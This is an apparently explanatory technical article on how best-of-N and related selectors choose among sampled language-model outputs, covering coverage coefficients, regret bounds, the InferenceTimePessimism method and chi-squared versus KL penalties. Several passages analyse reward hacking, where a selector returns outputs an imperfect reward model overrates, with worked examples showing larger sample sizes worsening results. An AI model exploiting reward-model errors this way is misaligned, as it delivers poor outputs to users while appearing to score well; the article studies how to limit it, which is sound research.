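# Coverage in base language models and whether it is enough for reliable output selection

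## How selection among samples works and what coverage means

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and a program draws a response at random from that distribution, so running the same prompt twice usually produces two different texts. Many methods use this variation by drawing several responses, scoring them and keeping one. The simplest, and one of the most widely used, is best-of-N, which draws N independent responses and returns the one with the highest score. Engineers use it on mathematics problems, on programming tasks where tests can check the result, and on open-ended requests where a second trained model supplies the score.

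Selection can only pick from the responses a model samples, so better scoring won't help much on a prompt where the model almost never writes a good one. Coverage is roughly how much probability the model gives to good responses. Researchers have defined it precisely in several ways, and the resulting values can differ by a factor of hundreds for the same model. Whether a model has "enough" coverage therefore depends partly on the definition.

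### One prompt and a perfect checker

Take a single prompt and a model that answers it correctly with probability p = 0.02. Suppose there is also a perfect checker, a program that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. Best-of-N then succeeds exactly when at least one of the N responses is correct. One draw fails with probability 1 − p = 0.98. The draws are independent, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which leaves

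success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Ten samples succeed 18% of the time, 50 samples 64% and 100 samples 87%. Getting to 99% takes 228.

Let W be the average number of samples needed to get the first correct answer. The first draw uses one sample, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the wait starts again. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p, or 50 samples when p = 1/50. Even then, 50 samples will all be wrong 36% of the time. For small p, the probability that all N samples are wrong is close to e^(−pN), which depends only on the product pN. A model a hundred times less likely to be right therefore needs about a hundred times as many samples for the same success rate, and if p is exactly zero, no number of samples helps.

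Each extra draw adds less to the success rate than the one before, since it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. At p = 0.02, the first draw adds 2 percentage points and the hundredth adds about 0.27. Improving the model helps much more when p is low than when it is high. A small gain in p raises the success rate by about N(1 − p)^(N−1) times that gain. With ten samples, the multiplier is about 8 at p = 0.02 and one hundred-millionth at p = 0.9.

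*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) checked this arithmetic on a sampling method whose draws are only nearly independent. In one test setting, the ordinary sampler never solved 61 of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On those 61, the new method raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 54 percentage points. On problems where single-sample accuracy already exceeded 35%, the gain was zero to three decimal places. Across GSM8K and a harder mathematics set, the measured gains were 2% to 16% larger than the independence formula predicts, so the formula is a decent guide even when the samples are not quite independent.

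### Base policy, comparator and reward

Few tasks have a perfect checker. Most of the vocabulary for the general case comes from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), which treats the choice among samples as a statistical problem about one fixed prompt.

The base policy π_ref is the language model that generates the candidates, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the action is the whole response. The true reward r* is the actual quality of a response, such as whether a proof is valid or how well a reply serves the person who asked. A selector normally has no access to r*, so it uses a reward model r̂, which estimates r* imperfectly. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest r̂. The perfect checker is the special case in which r̂ and r* agree and take only the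 values 0 and 1.

The comparator policy, π*, is a better distribution over responses, used as a benchmark for the selected output. It may be an optimal policy or a weaker one. Regret is the comparator's expected true reward minus the selector's.

A toy prompt with three possible responses makes these terms concrete.

| Response | Base policy π_ref | Comparator π* | Density ratio π*/π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
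| common | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| uncommon | 0.099999 | 0.499 | 4.99 |
| rare | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Suppose the common response is wrong (true reward 0) and the other two are right (true reward 1). The base policy then has an average reward of 0.1 and the comparator 0.5. Best-of-10 with a perfect reward model finds a right answer with probability 1 − 0.9^10, about 0.65, so its regret is −0.15. Regret can be negative because the analyst chooses the comparator, which need not be the best possible policy. Against a stricter comparator that never gives the common response, the regret would be +0.35.

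Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure regret by win rate, the probability that an output beats a fresh draw from the base policy, with a tie counting half. They do this because nobody observes a numerical r* for open-ended writing; people or models only say which of two responses they prefer. Regret is then the comparator's win rate minus the selector's. With right-or-wrong rewards, this regret is half the regret measured in reward. In the example above, the comparator has a win rate of 0.7, and the base policy has 0.5 against itself. With graded rewards, the two regrets may not be proportional, because a win rate ignores how much better the winning output is.

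An imperfect reward model makes reward hacking possible, which is the selection of outputs that score high under r̂ but are poor under r*. If the rare response in the example were worthless but the reward model gave it the top score, best-of-10 would return it about once in 100,000 runs, while best-of-N with a million samples would return it 63% of the time. With scores between 0 and 1, the reward model's average squared error on base-policy outputs could still be as low as one in a million, because the base policy almost never produces the misscored response. More sampling can therefore make the output worse, and the regret bounds in the next section address how much worse.

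### What a selector can never do

Even with a flawless reward model there is a hard limit. A selector can return a response only if at least one of its N draws was that response, and N draws give at most N chances. Whatever rule it follows, then,

probability of returning y ≤ N · π_ref(y).

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove this for any set of responses and any selection rule. In the example, a selector with ten samples can return the rare response with probability at most 0.00001, however it scores them, while the comparator returns it with probability 0.001. Matching the comparator on this response takes at least 1,000 samples. This number is the response's density ratio, the comparator's probability divided by the base policy's.

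The density ratio of a response is therefore a lower bound on the number of samples needed to return it as often as the comparator does. The formal measures of coverage all summarize these ratios in a single number, but they differ in how they do so.

### Four measures, one example

The average coverage coefficient C is the density ratio averaged over the comparator's own responses:

C = Σ π*(y) · π*(y)/π_ref(y).

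In the example, the three terms are 0.28, 2.49 and 1.00, so C ≈ 3.8. The rare response accounts for more than a quarter of C, although the comparator produces it only a thousandth of the time. Because C is an average, it does not show whether a value like 3.8 comes from moderate ratios on all responses or from one extreme ratio on a response the comparator rarely produces.

The uniform coverage coefficient C∞ is the largest density ratio, here 1,000. It can never be smaller than C, since a maximum is never below an average. It doesn't depend on how often the comparator gives the response with that ratio, so a response given once in a thousand times counts as much as one given half the time. Huang and colleagues expect C∞ to be far larger than C in general for real language models, which have enormous sets of possible texts.

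Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the single coefficient with a curve. Their coverage profile Cov_N is the share of the comparator's responses whose density ratio is at least N:

Cov_N = probability, under π*, that π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≥ N.

Here Cov_2 is 0.5, because the uncommon and rare responses both have ratios above 2. Cov_10 is 0.001, and Cov_N stays at that value up to N = 1,000. The curve is useful because N can stand for a sampling budget, so Cov_N gives the fraction of the comparator's behaviour that is out of reach at that budget. However, Cov_N doesn't measure how far a ratio is from the threshold. Cov_10 excludes a response with a ratio of 9.9 but counts one with a ratio of 10 as fully as one with a ratio of a billion.

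The E_M-divergence, which Sriraman and Block use, softens that cliff. Cap every density ratio at M and add up the comparator probability left over:

E_M = Σ max(0, π*(y) − M · π_ref(y)).

With M = 10, the common and uncommon responses contribute nothing to E_10, and the rare one contributes 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.00099, so E_10 and Cov_10 are nearly equal. At small M the two differ. Cov_4 is 0.5 while E_4 is only 0.1, because four samples already supply most of the comparator's probability on the uncommon response, and E_M counts only the remaining shortfall. E_M never exceeds Cov_M, but it doesn't show which responses fall short, since one large shortfall and many small ones can add up to the same total.

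E_M also has a direct meaning in terms of reward. Suppose only the rare response has any value, with a true reward of 1. The expected reward is then 0.001 for the comparator and 0.00001 for best-of-10 with a perfect reward model. The regret is the difference, 0.00099, which equals E_10.

The four numbers behave differently under two small changes to the example. The first change moves the comparator's 0.001 probability from the rare response to the uncommon one. The second makes the rare response a thousand times less likely under the base policy.

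| Measure | Original example | Comparator drops the rare response | Rare response 1,000 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1,003 |
| C∞ | 1,000 | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| Cov_10 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| E_10 | 0.00099 | 0 | 0.001 |

A response that the comparator produces once in a thousand times can raise C∞ from 5 to 1,000 if the base model rarely produces it. C barely changes at first, but it also becomes very large if the response is rare enough under the base model. Cov_10 and E_10 stay near 0.001, and with rewards between 0 and 1, losing the response would lower the expected reward by at most about that much. The thresholded measures therefore seem better for judging whether ten samples can do nearly as well as the comparator. C and C∞ are still useful in the theory because they also control how far errors in the reward model can spread.

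For all four measures, a larger value means worse coverage, even though a "large coverage coefficient" sounds like a good thing. If the base policy equals the comparator, C and C∞ are both 1, their lowest possible value, and Cov_N and E_M are zero for every threshold above 1.

The same measures apply to the opening case of p = 0.02. Suppose the comparator always answers correctly and chooses among correct answers in the same proportions as the base policy. Every correct answer then has density ratio 1/0.02 = 50, so C and C∞ are both 50, which is also the average number of samples needed to get a correct answer. Cov_N is 1 up to N = 50 and zero beyond it, and E_M falls linearly from 1 to 0 as M goes from 0 to 50. The measures conflict only when the ratios are unequal. E_N is a lower bound on a selector's shortfall, and the actual shortfall can be larger. Here E_50 is zero, yet best-of-50 still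 fails 36% of the time, because some runs contain several correct answers and others contain none.

None of the four formulas includes reward. They compare the base policy with a chosen comparator, so the same model gets different numbers if the comparator changes, even to an equally good one that words its responses differently. The formulas usually can't be computed either, because the comparator's probability for each response is normally unknown, as Chen and colleagues point out for the coverage profile. An exception is a comparator that is itself a model with readable probabilities, such as a larger model teaching a smaller one. Huang and colleagues keep one prompt fixed, but Chen and colleagues average over prompts, so Cov_N can be low even when a few prompts have very poor coverage.

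The coverage profile and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, both describe the log of the density ratio. Cov_N is the probability that this log is at least log N, and the KL divergence is its mean. Because it is a mean of logs, the KL divergence is a poor way to detect rare, badly covered responses. In the example, it is about 0.52, and the rare response contributes less than 0.01 of that.

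### Other quantities that go by the same name

Much of the experimental literature uses "coverage" differently. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the fraction of problems that at least one generated sample solves. This is the average over problems of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Higher values are better, the definition needs no comparator, and anyone who can check answers for correctness can measure it.

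*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) prefers the term "average success rate" to "coverage", because "coverage" suggests that each problem either is or is not solved after k attempts, when each actually has its own probability of being solved. The distinction matters because average accuracy can hide large differences between problems. For example, if every problem on one benchmark has p = 0.02, while on another half the problems have p = 0.04 and half have p = 0, single-sample accuracy is 2% on both. With 100 samples, the average pass@k is 87% on the first and 49% on the second, and more sampling cannot raise the second above 50%.

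*Pass@k* also doesn't measure selection. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of the *k* samples is correct, whether or not any available reward model would select that sample.

*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines coverage in another way, as the total probability the model gives to the distinct responses collected so far. By that definition, the common and uncommon responses in the example together cover 99.9999% of the distribution. This is a reasonable measure of how much of the model's own output has been explored, but it doesn't measure quality, so a set can score almost perfectly and still lack the one response a user needed. From here on, "coverage" refers to the density-ratio measures, and "pass@k" refers to the success rate under repeated sampling.

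### Where the measures come from

The coefficients come from offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn a good policy from a fixed dataset without collecting new data. A dataset that never records what the best policy would do is little help in finding that policy. Theorists measure the mismatch with concentrability coefficients, which compare how often a policy takes an action in a given situation with how often the data contain it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the classical form to Munos and Szepesvári in 2008. Early results required a bound on this ratio for every possible policy, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, equate with having adequate data on every situation and action. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation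 Learning*, showed that learning can succeed even when the data cover only the optimal policy. For a single decision, their coefficient is one divided by the best action's share of the data, the same 1/p as in the fifty-sample wait. Their coefficient is a maximum, like C∞. Averaged versions built on squared ratios, like C, were also in use by the time of *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage* (2023). Rashidinejad and colleagues also describe a precursor of reward hacking, in which a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward in the data can choose one that was tried only once and happened to score well, even when the best action makes up nine tenths of the dataset.

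The thresholded measures derive more from rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. It turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by accepting each candidate with probability equal to its density ratio divided by a constant M. If M is at least the largest ratio, accepted candidates follow the target distribution exactly, and one draw in M is accepted on average. C∞ therefore determines how many samples are needed. Block and Polyanskiy studied how many are needed when an approximate match is enough. In the three-response example, reproducing the comparator exactly, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting nothing, takes about 6,900 samples. Dropping the rare response shifts the target by only 0.001 and reduces the number of samples to 35. They also proved that no selector with n samples can bring its output distribution closer to the target than E_n,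 where distance means the largest gap in probability on any set of responses. However, rejection sampling requires the density ratios, and a real selector has only the reward model's scores.

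## The view that best-of-N needs uniform coverage and a cautious selector needs less

A selector relies on the reward model's scores, some of which are wrong. Huang and colleagues find that how much coverage is enough in that situation depends on the selector. Best-of-N gets the best possible kind of guarantee only if the uniform coverage coefficient C∞ is small. A more cautious selector, which limits how strongly it favours high scores, needs only a small average coefficient C to get the same kind of guarantee. They expect C to be far smaller than C∞ in language models, so on their account a model's coverage can be good enough for the cautious selector but too poor for best-of-N.

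### The sample-and-evaluate framework

In this setting, the selector can request independent responses to a fixed prompt from the base policy, and it receives the reward model's score r̂ with each one. It then returns one of the responses. It has no access to the true reward r*, the comparator policy or the internals of the language model. The only resource counted is N, the number of draws. Best-of-N and any other rule that picks among scored samples fit this description.

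The quality of the reward model enters through one number, its mean squared error on the base policy's own responses:

ε² = average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))² over responses y drawn from π_ref.

Rewards run from 0 to a known maximum, which is 1 in all the examples below. An ε² of 0.0001 could mean an error of 0.01 on every response. It could also mean perfect scores except on one response in 10,000, where the reward model gives a worthless response the maximum reward. The assumption allows both cases, so the guarantees below have to hold in both. They are worst-case results, and a particular reward model may do much better.

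### A limit on every selector

An average error on the base policy's responses translates into an average error on another policy's responses. For any policy π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error under π ≤ √(C_π · ε²),

where C_π is the average coverage coefficient with π in the comparator's place. Suppose the base policy lands in some set of responses one time in 16, and π always does, with the same proportions inside the set. Then C_π = 16. If all the reward model's error sits in that set and has size d, the mean squared error is d²/16, so ε² = 0.0001 allows d = 0.04. The reward model is off by 0.01 (in the root-mean-square sense) on the base policy's responses and by 0.04 on those of π.

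Huang and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable. Even with unlimited samples, no selector can guarantee a regret below the order of √(C·ε²) against every comparator whose coefficient is at most C. Their proof starts from a reward model that gives every response the same score. An adversary who knows the distribution of the selector's outputs can choose a comparator, then set the true rewards a little higher on responses the comparator gives more often than the selector does, and a little lower on the rest, keeping the mean squared error at ε². If the selector stays close to the base policy, the adversary chooses a comparator far from the base policy, with a coefficient of about C, and if the selector strays far from the base policy, the adversary uses the base policy as the comparator. In both cases, the selector's regret is at least a constant times √(C·ε²).

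For C = 16 and ε² = 0.0001, that is 0.04 with the constant dropped. The other rates in this section also omit constants and logarithms unless stated, so they are useful for comparing guarantees, not for predicting actual regret.

### The best-of-N bound, term by term

For best-of-N, the corresponding upper bound has two parts that depend on N:

regret ≲ C/N + √(N·ε²).

It applies once N exceeds C by a logarithmic factor.

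The first term is the loss from not finding good responses. C is the average density ratio over the comparator's responses, so at most a fraction C/M of those responses can have a ratio of M or more. Capping every ratio at M therefore removes at most C/M of the comparator's probability. A rejection sampler given the ratios could reproduce what remains with a few times M draws. Best-of-N doesn't have the ratios, but it returns the highest-scoring response from the same draws, so its score is at least as high as the rejection sampler's. Measured by r̂, best-of-N therefore falls short of the comparator by at most about C/N. This estimate can be very loose. In the three-response example of the previous section, C/10 is 0.38, but capping the ratios at ten removes only 0.001 of the comparator's probability.

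The second term, the reward-hacking term, accounts for the gap between r̂ and r*. Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely as a single draw does, so the coverage coefficient of its own output is at most N. The inequality from the previous subsection then bounds the average error on that output by √(N·ε²), which rises with N.

With C = 16 and ε² = 0.0001 the two terms behave as follows.

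| N | C/N | √(N·ε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 137 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 217 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 10,000 samples the bound promises nothing, because rewards only go up to 1.

To find the best N, set the two terms equal. C/N = √N·ε gives N^(3/2) = C/ε, so N = (C/ε)^(2/3), which is about 137 here. Putting this back into either term gives

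(C/ε)^(1/3) · ε = (C·ε²)^(1/3),

or 0.12 in the example. The exact minimum of the sum is at N = 217, but it scales in the same way.

Under the cube-root rate, improving the reward model reduces regret by a smaller factor. Halving the regret requires cutting the reward model's mean squared error to a quarter under the √(C·ε²) rate, but to an eighth under the cube-root rate.

### Why no choice of N closes the gap

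Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N loses as much as the upper bound allows, so the bound's weakness is not due to a loose proof.

An example with three responses shows how a large N can do damage. The comparator always gives the "right" response, which has a true reward of 1 and a base-policy probability of 1/16. The reward model slightly underrates it, at 0.97. The "flashy" response has a true reward of 0.68 and a probability of 1/2,000, but the reward model scores it 1. The third response has a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores it 0. The reward model's mean squared error is about 0.0001. Best-of-1,000 draws the flashy response 39% of the time and returns it whenever it appears, so the regret is about 0.12. Best-of-10,000 almost always draws it, and the regret rises to 0.31. The construction works for any N if the flashy response has probability 1/(2N) and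 the reward model overrates it by √(N·ε²), up to the limit of the reward range.

Small N fails for a different reason, which is that the draws can miss the valuable responses. An example uses an infinite list of responses numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The base policy gives them probabilities of 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, each a quarter of the one before. The comparator gives them 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each half of the one before, up to some cut-off. Beyond response 5, for example, the comparator has 1/32 of its probability and the base policy has 1/1,024. If only those later responses have any value, ten draws from the base policy include one with a probability of at most about 0.01, whatever the selection rule, while a single draw from the comparator does so with a probability of about 0.03. In general, for any N, the valuable responses can start far enough down the list to leave a shortfall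 of the order of 1/N.

Best-of-N therefore loses about 1/N when N is small and about √(N·ε²) when N is large. At N = ε^(−2/3), both losses are ε^(2/3), or about 0.05 for ε = 0.01, and any other N makes one of them larger. The comparator's coefficient C grows only logarithmically in this construction, so ε^(2/3) matches the upper bound's (C·ε²)^(1/3) up to logarithms. A selector with the best possible rate would lose only about ε, again up to logarithms.

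For every N there is a problem on which best-of-N does badly, but that problem differs with N. On the three-response problem, for example, best-of-100 has a regret of only about 0.02. The theorem therefore shows that any rule that sets N from C and ε alone will fail on some problem. An engineer who can measure true rewards on the task can still adjust N until the rewards stop rising. Huang and colleagues reply that the point at which more samples start to hurt may be impossible to know in practice, especially for individual prompts. That seems right for open-ended requests, where nobody grades the outputs before the user gets one, but less convincing for a benchmark with an answer key.

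### What a bounded C∞ changes

If no density ratio exceeds C∞, capping the ratios at M = C∞ throws away nothing. The only remaining way for the rejection sampler to fail is to accept none of its draws, and the probability of that falls exponentially. For N of at least C∞, the best-of-N bound becomes

regret ≲ e^(−N/C∞) + √(N·ε²).

The first term becomes negligible once N is a few times C∞, instead of shrinking slowly like C/N. Best-of-N can therefore stop at that N, before the second term has grown much. The resulting rate is √(C∞·ε²), so the square root is back, but with C∞ in place of C.

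With C∞ = 1,000, the guarantees compare like this:

| Guarantee | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for every selector | √(C·ε²) | 0.04 |
| Best-of-N, using C | (C·ε²)^(1/3) | 0.12 |
| Best-of-N, using C∞ | √(C∞·ε²) | 0.32 |

The last row gives the worst guarantee, despite its square root. Both best-of-N guarantees hold at once, so an engineer would tune N for the better one and the bound on C∞ would be no use. That bound helps only when C∞ is below (C/ε)^(2/3), the same 137 that balanced the two terms earlier. At C∞ = 50 the uniform guarantee would be 0.07. At C∞ = 16, equal to C, it would be 0.04 and best-of-N would match the lower limit. "Best-of-N needs uniform coverage" is therefore shorthand for saying that it needs C∞ close to C to get the best possible rate. It still has the cube-root guarantee when C∞ is large.

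C∞ can be far larger than C. In the list construction above, each step down the list doubles the density ratio and halves the comparator's probability, so every response before the cut-off adds one third to C. With the cut-off after response 30, C is 11 and C∞ is about a billion. Adding 30 more responses would raise C to 21 but multiply C∞ by about a billion. Huang and colleagues think this construction resembles real language models, whose probabilities are exponentials of internal scores. Multiplying such probabilities by an exponential of the reward produces this kind of comparator.

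Length has a similar effect. Suppose a text has 100 words, each chosen from two options. The base policy chooses evenly, and the comparator prefers one option 60% to 40%. The largest ratio is 1.2 for each word and 1.2^100, about 83 million, for the whole text. Sriraman and Block likewise consider bounded density ratios unlikely for reasonable comparators when rewards are graded, because modern models write long outputs. In this example, C also grows, from 1.04 for one word to about 50 for 100 words and more than 10^17 for 1,000. Replacing C∞ with C therefore helps a great deal, but long texts remain hard to cover.

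For tasks with right-or-wrong answers the two coefficients can be equal, and best-of-N then has no handicap to overcome.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Best-of-N has one setting, N. Raising it finds better responses but also removes the only restraint on reward hacking. InferenceTimePessimism, the selector that Huang and colleagues propose, controls reward hacking with a separate parameter, β. The idea of pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, where it means judging each option by the least favourable estimate consistent with the data.

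The method begins with a target distribution p, which maximizes

(average score r̂ under p) − β · (C_p − 1)/2.

Here C_p is the average coverage coefficient of p, and (C_p − 1)/2 is the χ²-divergence (chi-squared divergence) of p from the base policy, in the paper's convention. The penalty is zero if p is the base policy and rises as p puts more probability on responses the base policy rarely gives.

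The solution has a simple form. Moving a little probability onto a response gains its score and costs β times its current density ratio. At the optimum this net gain must be the same for every response that p uses. Call that common value λ. Then r̂(y) − β·p(y)/π_ref(y) = λ, and so

p(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β).

The normalizing constant λ is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. A response scoring below λ gets zero probability, and above λ the density ratio rises linearly with the score.

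The algorithm can't sum over all possible texts, so it estimates λ from N draws. It sorts the scores and finds the λ for which the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average 1 over the sample. Suppose five draws score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The table shows each draw's share of the target at three settings of β.

| Score | β = 0.02 (λ = 0.8) | β = 0.2 (λ = 0.375) | β = 1 (λ = −0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|
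| 0.9 | 100% | 52.5% | 27.2% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 32.5% | 23.2% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12.5% | 19.2% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2.5% | 17.2% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 13.2% |

A small β reproduces best-of-5 on this sample. A large one comes close to picking at random.

The last step is rejection sampling on another N draws from the base policy. The algorithm accepts each response with probability equal to its weight divided by M, where M = (1 − λ)/β is the largest possible weight. At β = 0.2, M is 3.125, so a draw with a score of 0.9 has an 84% chance of acceptance and a draw with a score of 0.5 has a 20% chance. The algorithm returns the first response it accepts, or one further ordinary draw if it accepts none. Rejection sampling is possible here because the target's density ratio depends only on the score.

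On the three-response problem, with β = 0.0025, λ is about 0.93. The flashy response still gets the largest density ratio, about 27, compared with about 16 for the right one. But the base model gives the flashy response a probability of only 1/2,000, so its probability under the χ² target is about 1.4%. The right response has a base probability of 1/16 and gets nearly all the target's probability. The target's regret is about 0.004, against 0.12 for best-of-1,000. The reward model makes the same mistake in both cases, but best-of-N picks the flashy response whenever it is sampled, while under the χ² target its slightly higher score raises its odds by only a limited factor.

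### Its guarantee, and why extra samples do no harm

For any β, and with enough samples, InferenceTimePessimism satisfies

regret ≲ √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β.

Most of the proof fits in a few lines if the algorithm samples from the exact target p. The target maximizes the penalized score, so the comparator can't beat it on that measure. The comparator's lead in plain score is therefore at most (β/2)·(C − C_p). Next come the errors in the scores. The reward model may underrate the comparator by up to √(C·ε²) and overrate p by up to √(C_p·ε²). The second of these is at most (β/2)·C_p + ε²/(2β), because the geometric mean of two numbers never exceeds their average. Adding everything up, the two terms in C_p cancel:

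regret ≤ √(C·ε²) + (β/2)·C + ε²/(2β).

That cancellation is the reason for choosing this penalty. The further p moves from the base policy, the more the reward model may overestimate its reward, and the χ² penalty grows fast enough to offset that possible error. The result doesn't depend on how poorly the base policy covers the other policies, or on C∞.

Setting β = ε/√C makes the last two terms sum to √(C·ε²), so the exact target's regret is at most 2√(C·ε²). With the running numbers, β is 0.0025 and the bound is 0.08. The bound has the same form as the lower limit for every selector, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

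The bound does not depend on N. More samples only bring the algorithm's output closer to a fixed target, in which no response can have a density ratio above 1 + 1/β (401 in the example), whereas best-of-N allows ratios up to N. More samples can still lower the true reward if a smaller sample happened to do better than the guarantee. Huang and colleagues call the algorithm scaling-monotonic in the limited sense that extra samples never take it below the guaranteed level.

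The guarantee holds for every comparator at once, including the base policy itself, for which C = 1. At β = 0.0025, the three terms are then 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.04, so the output is, up to constants, at most about 0.05 worse than an ordinary sample from the base policy.

The algorithm needs about 1/β draws, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Before the logarithm, that is 400 draws, compared with 137 for best-of-N at its best N. Huang and colleagues show that some extra sampling is unavoidable. Even with C close to 1, there are problems on which every selector using N draws, with N below about 1/ε, has a regret of order 1/N. A regret near ε therefore takes about 1/ε samples, whereas best-of-N would use ε^(−2/3) samples and have the worse regret rate.

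*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also supports pessimism. It assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve with mean zero, and proves that a suitably pessimistic selector does strictly better than best-of-N in that model. Even if selection used the true rewards, the expected reward of the best of N samples would be at most √(2 log N) standard deviations. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises that limit from 3.0 to 4.3. The same increase multiplies the reward-hacking term in the worst-case bound for best-of-N by ten. The two calculations rest on different assumptions, but they suggest that large N is a poor choice when the scores are unreliable, because the possible gain levels off early.

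### Why KL regularization is weaker

Language model training commonly penalizes distance from the base policy, usually measured by KL divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this penalty is too weak to prevent reward hacking. They study training on a fixed set of human preferences, where a model's true quality often falls while its score under the reward model keeps rising. Their analysis suggests that this happens because the algorithms use the data badly, not because the data contain too little information. Replacing the KL penalty with a χ² penalty allows learning to succeed when the data cover only the comparator, which is the weaker of the two conditions from offline reinforcement learning described earlier.

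The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while the χ²-divergence averages the ratio itself. A response that p gives a million times as often as the base policy therefore contributes about 14 per unit of probability to the KL divergence and half a million to the χ²-divergence. The KL-regularized target is proportional to

π_ref(y) · e^(r̂(y)/β),

so its weights rise exponentially with the score. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) makes the same contrast, describing the χ² weights as linear and the resulting strategy as the more pessimistic.

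Suppose one response has a score of 1 and a base-policy probability of one in a million, and every other response has a score of 0. At β = 0.05, the KL target multiplies that response's weight by e^20, about 485 million, which raises its probability to 99.8%. The χ² target multiplies its probability by 21, to about two in 100,000. If the high score is a mistake, sampling from the KL target almost always returns a bad response, even though the scores' mean squared error is only one in a million.

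β arguably means different things under the two penalties, so KL may need a larger value. A larger β would help in this case, since at β = 0.1 the response gets only about 2%. But it also weakens the preference for responses that really are better, and on some problems the KL target misses the √(C·ε²) guarantee for every value of β.

A selector using the KL target could also need a number of samples exponential in 1/β just to carry out its own rule. Rejection sampling needs a number of draws at least comparable to the largest density ratio of its target. That ratio is at most 1 + 1/β for χ², but for KL it can approach e^(1/β) when the high-scoring response is rare enough. At β = 0.05 the two limits are 21 and 485 million, and halving β raises them to 41 and about 2 × 10^17.

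The χ² limit holds only if scores stay within a known range. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) clips the learned scores to fixed bounds before applying the same reweighting to responses that pass an imperfect constraint check. Without clipping, a single huge score could still give one response most of the probability.

### What the choice of β presupposes

The best β is ε/√C, but neither quantity is known in practice, because C depends on a comparator no one has specified and ε depends on true rewards. In the running example, β·C and ε²/β are both 0.04 at the ideal β. A β ten times too large raises β·C to 0.4, and one ten times too small raises ε²/β to 0.4. Both are worse than the 0.12 that best-of-N achieves at its ideal N, so the cautious selector keeps its theoretical advantage only if β is right to within a factor of about three. Best-of-N is no easier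 to tune, since its ideal N also depends on C and ε. An N ten times too large gives 0.37, and one ten times too small gives more than 1. With InferenceTimePessimism, however, only β needs careful tuning, and N can be as large as the budget allows.

The right β depends on C, but the guarantee covers all comparators at once, so choosing β amounts to choosing how demanding a comparator to compete with. With ε = 0.01, for example, β = 0.0025 is the right setting for C = (ε/β)² = 16. The guarantee still covers comparators with larger coefficients, but its β·C term is larger for them.

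ε is harder, because the errors that matter most can sit in responses too rare for a test set to contain. An engineer might have people grade 1,000 base-policy responses and compare the grades with the scores. If the reward model's only failure is an error of 1 on one response in 10,000, the engineer has a 90% chance of never seeing it and would estimate ε² as zero. The true value is 0.0001. Both C and ε also vary from prompt to prompt, so a single β for a whole task will be too bold on some prompts and too timid on others. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues compared several values of β and reported the best, which takes access to true rewards.

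The tuning problem stems from the decision to measure the reward model by its squared error. Sriraman and Block point out that the χ²-divergence, and with it C, appears in the theory only because it pairs mathematically with squared error. They instead measure both the reward model and the final output by pairwise comparisons, and by that standard a well-tuned best-of-N is already optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

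## The view that best-of-N is already optimal when outputs are compared in pairs

To train a reward model, engineers usually have people, or sometimes a strong language model, pick the better of two responses, then fit a scoring function to many such choices. Sriraman and Block think a theory of selection should likewise depend only on which of two responses is better, so they use win rate. They object to squared error because multiplying every score by ten can make a small squared error large without changing which response best-of-N returns. They measure coverage with the E_M-divergence instead of C or C∞.

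### Win rate and pairwise error

Written as a formula, the win rate of a policy π is

R(π) = P(r*(y) > r*(y′)) + ½ · P(r*(y) = r*(y′)),

where y comes from π and y′ is an independent draw from the base policy. This is also the average percentile of the policy's outputs among base-policy responses, so an output that beats 97% of what the base policy writes contributes 0.97.

Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's error by drawing two responses from the base policy and checking whether r̂ and r* rank them the same way. A reversed ranking counts as an error of 1, and a tie under only one of r̂ and r* counts as ½. The average is the pairwise error, ε_pw. A value of 0.001 means roughly that the reward model misranks one pair in a thousand.

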